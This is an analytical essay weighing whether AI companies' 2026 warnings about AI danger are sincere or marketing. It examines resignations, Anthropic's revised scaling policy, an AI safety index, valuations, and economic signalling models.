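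A July 2017 interview is clearer. Amodei, by then at OpenAI, told the *80,000 Hours* podcast, "I mainly work on safety", and described a safety team of two, himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. His call in September 2026 for AI companies to coordinate and slow down is recognisably the same idea. OpenAI in 2017 was a non-profit with no product, so he was not advertising one, although it did need donors.

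Sam Altman's 2015 blog post about superhuman machine intelligence also predates OpenAI, but by less than a year. That makes it weaker evidence, since Altman may already have been thinking about starting something.

Amodei expressed these fears at least seven years before Anthropic existed, so it is hard to argue that he adopted them to raise its valuation. A critic can still say that commercial interest has since changed how forcefully he warns, or which models he warns about. The statements from 2013 and 2017 are about AI in general and contain nothing about whether any 2026 model was too dangerous to sell.

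### Whether the plot would make sense

Alexander also argues that a company trying to make money would not behave like this. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders responded to one warning by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". This offers some support for Alexander's argument, because few businesses would seek publicity that helps a senator argue for halting their work.

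In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 16 August, though, Amodei agreed that people have a negative view of AI but did not think he or other leaders had caused most of it by talking about risks. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Ordinary people, he said, have suspected for decades that companies, governments and the technology industry are "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and AI is only the latest case. He thought a cheerful advertising campaign would fail because people now hear the promise that AI will cure cancer as a cliché or a deception, and said that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He also said it was fair to criticize AI companies, including his own, for not yet delivering the benefits they promised.

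Polls from before most of the warnings do show wide distrust of technology executives, as he says. But this explanation also clears him of blame. If it is right, the warnings lose the companies little public goodwill, and issuing them for profit would be less foolish than Alexander thinks. A later section considers whether the warnings help the companies with investors and customers. Companies also sometimes adopt foolish plans, so this part of Alexander's argument is the weakest of the three.

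### People who gave up money to speak

Some of the people who warn have left the companies, and put their own money at risk by leaving. When Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although by Alexander's account the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. That May, after press reports about the clause, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. He later started a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

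Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 prompted the senator's promise, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

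Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Alexander writes that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars, but Mills gives no figure. Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI, so he would still profit if fear of AI raised the value of the industry. But he accused OpenAI in the same posts, and if he had been working to a marketing plan, he would have waited two months to collect his Anthropic shares and then published the same message.

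Coxon's inside account matters as much as what he gave up. Critics have no testimony from staff that the warnings are a sales tactic, and Coxon, a former employee with no remaining stake in Anthropic, said the opposite. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

Colleagues largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026).

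### Sincere people can be wrong

This evidence makes it likely that Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon mean what they say, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular technical claim is accurate. Alexander writes that at OpenAI, Amodei was "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisted that their work was too dangerous to release. Someone who behaves like that in private, among colleagues who find it tiresome, is surely sincere. He may still be poor at telling a dangerous model from a harmless one, and Amodei was among those who raised the false alarm over GPT-2.

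A sincere warning can still be weak evidence. Suppose an anxious but honest researcher would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, so by Bayes' rule a reader who saw a 20% chance that a model was dangerous should raise it to only about 27% after a warning. The researcher's warning, like an advertiser's, would probably have come even if the model were harmless. To learn more from it, a reader needs to know how often the researcher gives no warning.

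The defenders can answer with the forecasting record. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that AI researchers and professional forecasters had expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. A reader who took "in six months" from a chief executive to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well. The clearest example is mathematics. The median researcher in Grace's 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054, and the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

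The outside experts' calmer timetable, which counted against Alexander's first argument, has therefore held up poorly. But Todd's comparison covers how fast AI improves, and the warnings also make claims about what improved AI will do. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that AI models might be able to take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. A good record on mathematics makes that timescale more believable, but it doesn't measure how well the internet's defenders would resist.

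### Who chooses the message, and who chooses the job

A sincere researcher may work for a company in which other people decide what to publicise. If a worried scientist writes ten findings, a commercially minded colleague can put the most impressive one in the launch announcement, and every word of it may be honest. Alexander retells a story from The New Yorker in which both types worked at OpenAI. In 2017 Page Hedley, an adviser hired by Amodei, presented the company's executives with a plan to avert an arms race through a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press in September 2026 suspected that the companies themselves, Anthropic and OpenAI, were using their rhetoric to seek public favour and to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to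 the agency's report on PBS News.

The best argument that the warnings are sincere is that many of them did not come through a publicity department. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan, for example, would be unlikely to appear in marketing material. But this argument applies only to what employees post under their own names, so official announcements are still open to the objection that they are marketing.

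The agreement among employees is also weaker evidence than it looks because people who already fear AI may seek out jobs at AI companies. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI business, said of the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff, "I think we should believe them", because so many people were giving them. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that worried employees should keep their jobs, and rejects "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that they should resign and speak out. Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, but wants a fallback in which companies run by worried people lead the race and use their lead to do safety research at the last moment. He says that the AI safety community expected to need this fallback from its beginnings until about 2023. A company staffed partly on that reasoning will contain many frightened people whatever its models can do, so agreement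 among a thousand employees is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who reached their opinions independently.

Recruitment of this kind does not support the marketing theory, since people who took a job because of their fears are not inventing them for customers. It also explains conduct that can look like proof of bad faith. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it is natural to ask whether people who believe in the danger and build the technology at full speed are "some kind of death cult". Someone who accepts Alexander's fallback can do both without lying. Buterin objects that in practice the fallback is the same as racing ahead.

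### What is left of the marketing claims

If the speakers are sincere, critics are wrong to say that executives raise alarms in order to make AI look powerful. Serazio's milder claim, that the warnings help to sell the product "intentional or not", could still be true, because a customer's reaction does not depend on what the executive privately believes. Sincerity also answers only part of the claim about distraction. A frightened executive is not scheming to hide copyright theft, but may still take up time that a legislature needed to deal with it. Experts, at least, seem able to worry about both kinds of problem: 86% of the participants in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The complaint that earlier alarms came to nothing is about accuracy, and a false alarm makes the next one just as much less credible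 whether or not it was honest.

Sincerity does least to answer the claim about regulation. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence itself for decisions that concentrate AI in fewer hands and make it less transparent, and its argument does not depend on a hidden motive. Alexander's fallback plan gives believers a reason to want such an outcome, since it works best when the worried companies are as far ahead as possible. An executive who believes that rivals are reckless has more reason to want them restrained than one who only wants their customers. Such an executive's proposals should be judged by whom they bind. The California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 put its heaviest duties on companies of Anthropic's size.

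## The view that the promise of safety is the marketing

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but doubt any particular company's claim that it can handle the danger, which they see as the sales pitch. Anthropic attracts most of this criticism because it has emphasized safety more than its rivals have. Some of the criticism comes from former allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it.

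### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), "yet races to build it first". Its signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it, and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

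More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

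The wording allowed people with different views to sign. The signatories attribute the fear of self-improving AI to Anthropic, so a person can sign without sharing it. "Self-serving regulation" can mean rules too strict for small rivals or too weak to protect the public. Gary Marcus, who had called the Mythos Preview announcement overblown, signed too. The list is therefore good evidence that people with very different outlooks distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence that they agree on why. A few signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

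The Center for AI Safety made more specific charges in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin, the Center charges that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Anthropic seems not to have published a direct reply. Amodei came closest the next day, when he promised at the opening of trading that Anthropic would spend "as long as is necessary" on training and releasing its models to be sure they were safe and under human control. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, also reports an interview in which Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. He said Anthropic would perhaps drive at 90 and use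 the rest of the gain to build the model properly. A critic could point out that even the cautious speed is 50% faster than the old one.

Amodei had given a more general defence in October, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked why anyone should trust the company. Calvin was unhappy about draft legislation that Anthropic had secretly circulated to lawmakers. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company that builds responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for everyone else.

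### How an assurance can mislead without a false sentence

A company might promise stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly help" a novice build a biological weapon, which is roughly the test Anthropic had in mind when it added protections to Claude Opus 4. If novices do somewhat better with the model than without it, the staff can decide that the help was not significant, and nobody can prove them wrong. The company would have much less discretion if it promised to act once the model raised the share of novices who complete a set laboratory task from 10% to at least 30%, because a result of 35% would meet that threshold.

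In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades AI companies, reviewers urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Qualitative thresholds have some merit, because a precise threshold on a poor test gives false confidence. But a company that relies on judgement should say so, and say whose judgement it is.

An AI company's own staff usually choose the safety threshold, design the test, run it and interpret the result, and its executives then decide whether to release the model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders could override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. A company with any of these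 arrangements could truthfully announce that it had tested its model against its safety framework.

A company can also rewrite its safety policy. The statement "We follow our safety policy" remains true even if managers loosen the policy the day before releasing a model. It reassures people only because they assume the company won't change the policy when following it would hurt its business.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

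Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The company would test its models for dangerous abilities, strengthen its protections whenever a model crossed a threshold, and hold back if those protections were not ready. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the pledge in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as meaning that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

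The promise already had an exception. From October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without comparable protections, reasoning that it would then be adding little to the total risk. Few of the people who repeated the promise mentioned this exception.

In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic made the exception nearly the rule. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to delay development only if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If the danger were serious and Anthropic were level with OpenAI, the old policy would have required it to stop unless it invoked the exception, while the new one lets it continue without breaking any promise. Several companies are close enough together that executives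 could nearly always find grounds to deny having a clear lead.

Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe", because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism reported that federal law did not bind Anthropic's competitors to similar rules, and that the company argued its safety research would go out of date while the rest of the industry built more powerful models. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic offered regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited it for committing to third-party audits.

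The argument has some force, because a promise to pause achieves little if a less careful company releases an equally dangerous model three months later. But the argument assumes that rivals and governments would ignore the pause. If a leading AI company gave up revenue because it feared its own model, legislators would have better evidence of danger than essays can provide. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. A commitment to stop matters mainly when stopping would hurt the business, so a company that withdraws it as stopping becomes harder has withdrawn most of what it offered.

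In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic is dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that its policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now. Before Anthropic changed the promise, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, had questioned how the company would ever decide to halt, and suggested that fundraising and competition drove its decisions more than formal safeguards did.

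When Anthropic changed its policy in February, it published the new version with its reasons, and the press covered it, so the MisAnthropic signatories are unfair to say that it weakened its pledges "quietly". Its later statements are more open to criticism. When Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic defended itself by pointing to its testing and its scaling policy, which, in the words of City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, "sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". That is accurate, since the policy still contains a condition for slowing down, but a reader who remembered the older promise would have taken more comfort from it than the current one justifies.

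Amodei attached no condition about competitors to his pledge in November, so taken literally he promised more than the policy does. He also didn't say who would judge when Anthropic had enough confidence in a model, or by what test. If Anthropic means the stronger promise, it could put that promise back into the policy, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had recommended in July. The timing of the pledge may matter legally, because he made it on the day investors were buying shares.

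### The AI Safety Index

For the summer 2026 edition of the Index, the Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Its staff gathered public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, and five returned it. Seven reviewers then graded each company in each area from A to F against an absolute standard, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Six of the reviewers were academics (Stuart Russell, Robert Trager, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Yi Zeng and David Krueger), and the seventh was Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode.

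| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

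The reviewers gave Anthropic a D+ for "existential safety", which covers a company's plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control. Anthropic's reputation depends on this area more than any other, and OpenAI got the same grade. The reviewers still ranked Anthropic first overall, so a customer choosing between suppliers could reasonably call it the safest of the nine. The D+ is more informative for a citizen asking whether anyone should build such systems.

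The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. This also counts against Amodei's idea of a race to the top, because on pauses the companies seem to have lowered the standard together, although most also published fuller safety frameworks.

The obvious objection to the Index is that its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the issue. Four months after the Index came out, the institute's chair, Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed the MisAnthropic Statement, as did Krueger. In the institute's press release *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". The release also quotes the signatories as wanting to "curb Anthropic's political influence",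 but those words do not appear in the published Statement. Two of the Index's 37 indicators reward a company for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its questionnaire and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised.

These two indicators cannot have mattered much. If every area and indicator had equal weight, a company would have scored about 0.14 higher with full marks on both than with none. That could change a letter grade, since OpenAI fell from C+ to C by scoring 0.02 below the boundary of 2.3. But it would not close the gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI, and hostility to Anthropic would not explain why it came first. The level of the grades is harder to defend than the ranking, because it depends on how much safety seven people think is enough, and the institute keeps their individual marks confidential.

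The reviewers relied largely on what the companies had published or written in their questionnaires, so even without bias, a company that documents its safety work well has an advantage over one that does equally good work but writes less about it. Outside auditors with access to internal records could correct for this.

### Overstating and understating the danger

Critics who think the warnings are advertising expect a company to make its models sound more dangerous than they are, while those who distrust the assurances expect it to make them sound safer. After an announcement like that of Mythos Preview, the first group would look for signs that the software flaws were minor, and the second for signs that the safeguards failed. Both suspicions can be correct, because a company can exaggerate both its model's abilities and its control over the model.

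Warnings about AI's dangers and promises of safety support each other commercially, because a reputation for safety is worth little to a company if nobody is afraid of the product. Altman's joke about the bomb and the shelter followed this logic, and Huamani reports that critics of Anthropic object that it emphasizes catastrophe "while positioning itself as the logical solution". A company that wanted to profit in this way would warn people about AI in general and reassure them about its own.

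An AI company might also tell different audiences different things. Tegmark accuses Anthropic of having "two faces", warning the public of extinction while boasting to investors about self-improving AI. The Future of Life Institute cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". The charge of secrecy fits that presentation better than it fits Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, which both investors and the public could read. The prospectus devotes 93 pages to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though a company selling shares has to list its risks and protects itself by listing them fully.

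Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, thinks the public hears too little. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to which company Coxon had been criticising, and the closest he came to an answer was a remark about the "chance that things go wrong". If Amodei's own estimate is anywhere near Hubinger's, he passed up an opportunity to frighten a large television audience, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that he uses fear as marketing.

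## Whether warnings of danger pay: valuation and competition

The marketing theory requires warnings to be good for business, which depends on the audience. Axios suggested in March that bleak talk frightens consumers but helps with investors and large business customers, because it implies that only a few companies can build such a powerful technology safely. Governments and potential recruits are listening too, and a company can't warn one group without the others hearing. A warning that helps it raise money may therefore also prevent it from building a data centre.

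### Gains and losses with each audience

Investors pay for future profits. When a company warns that its model can break into any operating system, it tells them that the model can do valuable work, but it also makes strict regulation more likely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported that AI shares fell sharply after the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections because investors feared tougher rules. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a week. Nolan added that safety fears, "often voiced by Anthropic", had already unsettled the market.

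Anthropic did not use fear of extinction to sell its shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in October, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, played the danger down "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal business (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That is an odd choice if executives thought such fear raised the share price, although lawyers also influence the wording of a prospectus. Anthropic gave more emphasis to what its models could do. Nolan reports that in an amendment on 10 November, the company said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI development, driven largely by AI doing the research. That statement would alarm a safety researcher, but a fund manager might read it as a growth forecast.

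The Mythos Preview announcement had an obvious benefit with business customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, more than 40 organisations got access, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic gave the companies testing the model up to $100 million in usage credits. Some of the largest possible customers therefore got a free trial. Everyone else had to wait, and a delayed sale may go to a competitor. The extra demand was also of doubtful value, except as a chance to raise prices, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity that spring and struggled to serve its existing customers.

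A company that warns officials of a danger gets meetings with them and may help write the rules. Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the government's cybersecurity agency about Mythos Preview. The Associated Press wrote, in a report carried by ABC News, that the AI companies saw Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. But a company that alarms officials can't control how they respond, and they may write rules it doesn't want.

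A company's reputation for taking the danger seriously attracts researchers who are worried about it, and few people can do this work. The same reputation makes a resignation like Coxon's more damaging. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

The harm to AI companies is easiest to see in public opposition. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Axios also reported that, in one week of spring 2026, Maine moved towards a statewide ban on data centres and a $6 billion project in Missouri collapsed after voters removed half the city council over it. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Warnings explain only part of this opposition. People who live near a planned data centre usually object to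 its demand for electricity and water, and would do so even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction.

These costs also fall on companies that issued no warning. Suppose a company with a fifth of the industry warns about its own new model, and the resulting hostility costs the industry $10 billion. The company bears $2 billion of that. If the warning brings it prestige worth $3 billion, it comes out $1 billion ahead while its rivals lose $8 billion. Alexander's point that the warnings would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot is stronger for the industry as a whole than for a single company advertising a single model. It is also stronger for warnings about AI in general, because rivals then share the prestige as well as the hostility.

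### Valuations in 2026

Critics often point to Anthropic's valuation. About two months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company's valuation "leapt up after that". He called its method "scare, hype, release" because Anthropic had by then put guardrails on a model of the same class and begun selling it to everyone.

Anthropic's valuation certainly rose. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the terms of a later private round, Series H, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives the figure after the listing. OpenAI's figures are only targets. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June the valuation it hoped for. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes,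 2026) reported that the company had lowered its aims after investors showed less interest than it had expected.

| When (2026) | Company | Valuation | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | $380 billion | Private round of $30 billion | Axios |
| Later, before the listing | Anthropic | $965 billion | Private round of $65 billion | EconoTimes |
| June | OpenAI | $1 trillion | Hoped-for value at listing | Dina |
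| September | OpenAI | $1.4 trillion or more | Target for a round of $30 billion | EconoTimes |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Up to $1.4 trillion | Top of the price range, $78 a share | Nolan |
| 19 November | Anthropic | $1.3 trillion | First day's close, about $97 a share | Bhuiyan |
| 1 December | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Target for a round of up to $20 billion | EconoTimes |

The two November figures for Anthropic are not comparable. The higher one is "fully diluted", meaning it counts options and other rights to future shares, while the lower one apparently counts only existing shares. On the fully diluted count, Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion at the first day's closing price.

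Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June, published its prospectus on 26 October and sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which for a time valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The next day they fell by more than 10% as investors sold AI shares generally. The $119.5bn total in Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) includes a private sale of stock to partners such as Google and Nvidia. OpenAI has not listed and now expects to do so in the first half of 2027.

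Anthropic's revenue grew fast enough to explain its valuation without Mythos Preview. Annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion in December 2025 to about $30 billion in April 2026. At a constant multiple of revenue, the valuation would have more than tripled over those four months, while in the private rounds it rose about two and a half times. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter. By the end of October, annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion.

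Altman joined the public warnings in September, and by December his company, OpenAI, had cut its target valuation by at least $150 billion. Critics who credit the Mythos announcement with Anthropic's rise should, by the same reasoning, blame the September warnings for OpenAI's cut. Revenue and the mood of the market are simpler explanations for both.

### What an event study would need

Economists separate the effect of an announcement from everything else with an event study. They calculate how far a share's return departed from the return that its past behaviour would have led investors to expect:

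abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β measures how strongly it moves with the market. The researcher estimates both from some months of earlier trading. If a share has an α of 0 and a β of 1.5, and the market falls 2%, the expected return is −3%. If the share rises 1% instead, its abnormal return is 4 percentage points. The researcher then checks whether that is large compared with the share's usual daily variation.

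Nobody could do this for Anthropic in April, because a private company has no daily share price and its funding rounds are months apart. A researcher could study listed companies that own part of Anthropic, but the effect on a company as large as Google would be hard to detect.

The nearest thing to a test of whether warnings pay came late on 2 December, when eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged organisations to upgrade their encryption quickly. US agencies had already warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. MarketWatch called the joint statement unprecedented (*Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns*, 2026). US shares slipped the next day (Choe, *Bitcoin drops toward $53,000, and U.S. stocks slip after a warning*, 2026), but Anthropic's rose to a record $123.18 and were up about 7% in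 the early afternoon (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, were each up about 17%, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was down 8.5%.

The warning seems to have paid, especially for the companies selling protection. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, because its shares had been trading for only nine days before 3 December, too few to estimate α or β. They had also just risen 34% in a week, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing power to AI developers, rose 23% and 18% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*). If a share this volatile moves by 5% on an ordinary day, a 7% move is unremarkable. Subtracting the rise in CoreWeave and Nebius would not isolate the effect of Anthropic's own news either, because good news for Anthropic also helps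 the companies that sell it computing power.

Investors may also have been responding to the new cryptography results that Anthropic had published on 30 November, rather than to the warning. An internal Claude model had discovered the results, which gave investors new evidence of what Anthropic's models could do. EconoTimes noted that an earlier rise in Anthropic's shares had coincided with Amodei's proposal for federal AI legislation, but that the timing did not establish a cause.

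No event study of AI companies' warnings seems to exist. A useful one would cover many announcements, including those followed by a fall in share prices, and determine the hour when investors learned of each. It would exclude any made within a day or two of financial results or a product launch. It would also have to compare warnings with announcements of equally impressive abilities that mentioned no danger. Without that comparison, a rise in share prices might show only that investors like capable models.

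### Cheap talk and costly signals

Even if warnings pay, some could still be informative. Two well-known economics papers deal with when an interested party's message should be believed.

Cheap talk is a statement that is no harder for the speaker to make when it is false. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of it, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows some fact and a receiver acts on what the sender says. Suppose the sender is a company that knows how dangerous an AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every level equally likely, and the receiver is a government choosing how strongly to respond. The government wants its response to equal the danger. The company wants a response higher by a fixed amount, b, perhaps because alarm brings it attention. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

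The company can credibly say only which of a few broad bands the danger falls into, because the government would expect it to add a little to any exact number. When b is 0.1, at most two bands are possible, "low" for danger below 0.3 and "high" for danger above it. The government responds to each message with the middle of its band, 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose model is at 0.25 would like a response of 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". If b is 0.25 or more, the government can learn nothing from any message.

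Unbacked statements can therefore carry some information, but only coarse information, when speaker and listener want roughly the same thing. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker who would mislead either of two listeners in private may have to be honest when addressing both, because a lie that helps with one listener hurts with the other. AI companies are partly in this position, since investors and worried voters read the same posts.

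A costly signal is an act that observers can learn from because it would cost too much for someone whose claim was false. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence used the example of schooling. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs an able worker 0.5 in effort and costs the others 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, an able worker spends 0.75 to gain 1 and goes to school. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't go. Employers can then identify the able workers from their schooling, even if it taught them nothing.

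### Withholding a model as a signal

Refusing to sell a model looks like a costly signal because the company gives up revenue. Suppose a company gains V if people believe its model is dangerous. Withholding the model costs H for an honest company, whose model really is dangerous, and B for a bluffing one, whose model is harmless. H is normally smaller than B, because withholding spares the honest company the lawsuits, emergency repairs and angry customers that a release would bring. Withholding distinguishes the two companies only if V is greater than H and less than B, so that only the honest company gains from it.

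Suppose that selling a new model for the next few months would bring in $2 billion of profit, and that selling a dangerous one would also lead to $1.5 billion of damage to the company. Withholding then costs the bluffing company $2 billion and the honest one $0.5 billion. If being believed is worth $1 billion, only the honest company withholds. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results (all amounts are invented, in billions of dollars):

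| Situation | H | V | B | Who withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, enough computers to serve it | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Only the honest company |
| Model too expensive to serve, so sales would earn only 0.3 | −1.2 | 1 | 0.3 | Both |
| Large share sale ahead, so belief is worth more | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | Both |
| Restraint earns little credit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | Neither |

In the second case, the honest company saves money by withholding the model, and the bluffing company gives up so little that the publicity more than makes up for it. Withholding an unfinished model has the same effect, because a company can't lose sales of a product that isn't ready.

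Outsiders seldom know which of these situations a company is in, so they have to allow for several. A reader might think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that companies withhold 90% of their dangerous models. If companies also withhold just 5% of their harmless models, learning that this model was withheld should raise the reader's estimate to about 82%. If they withhold half of their harmless models, because they often lose little by bluffing, the estimate should rise only to about 31%.

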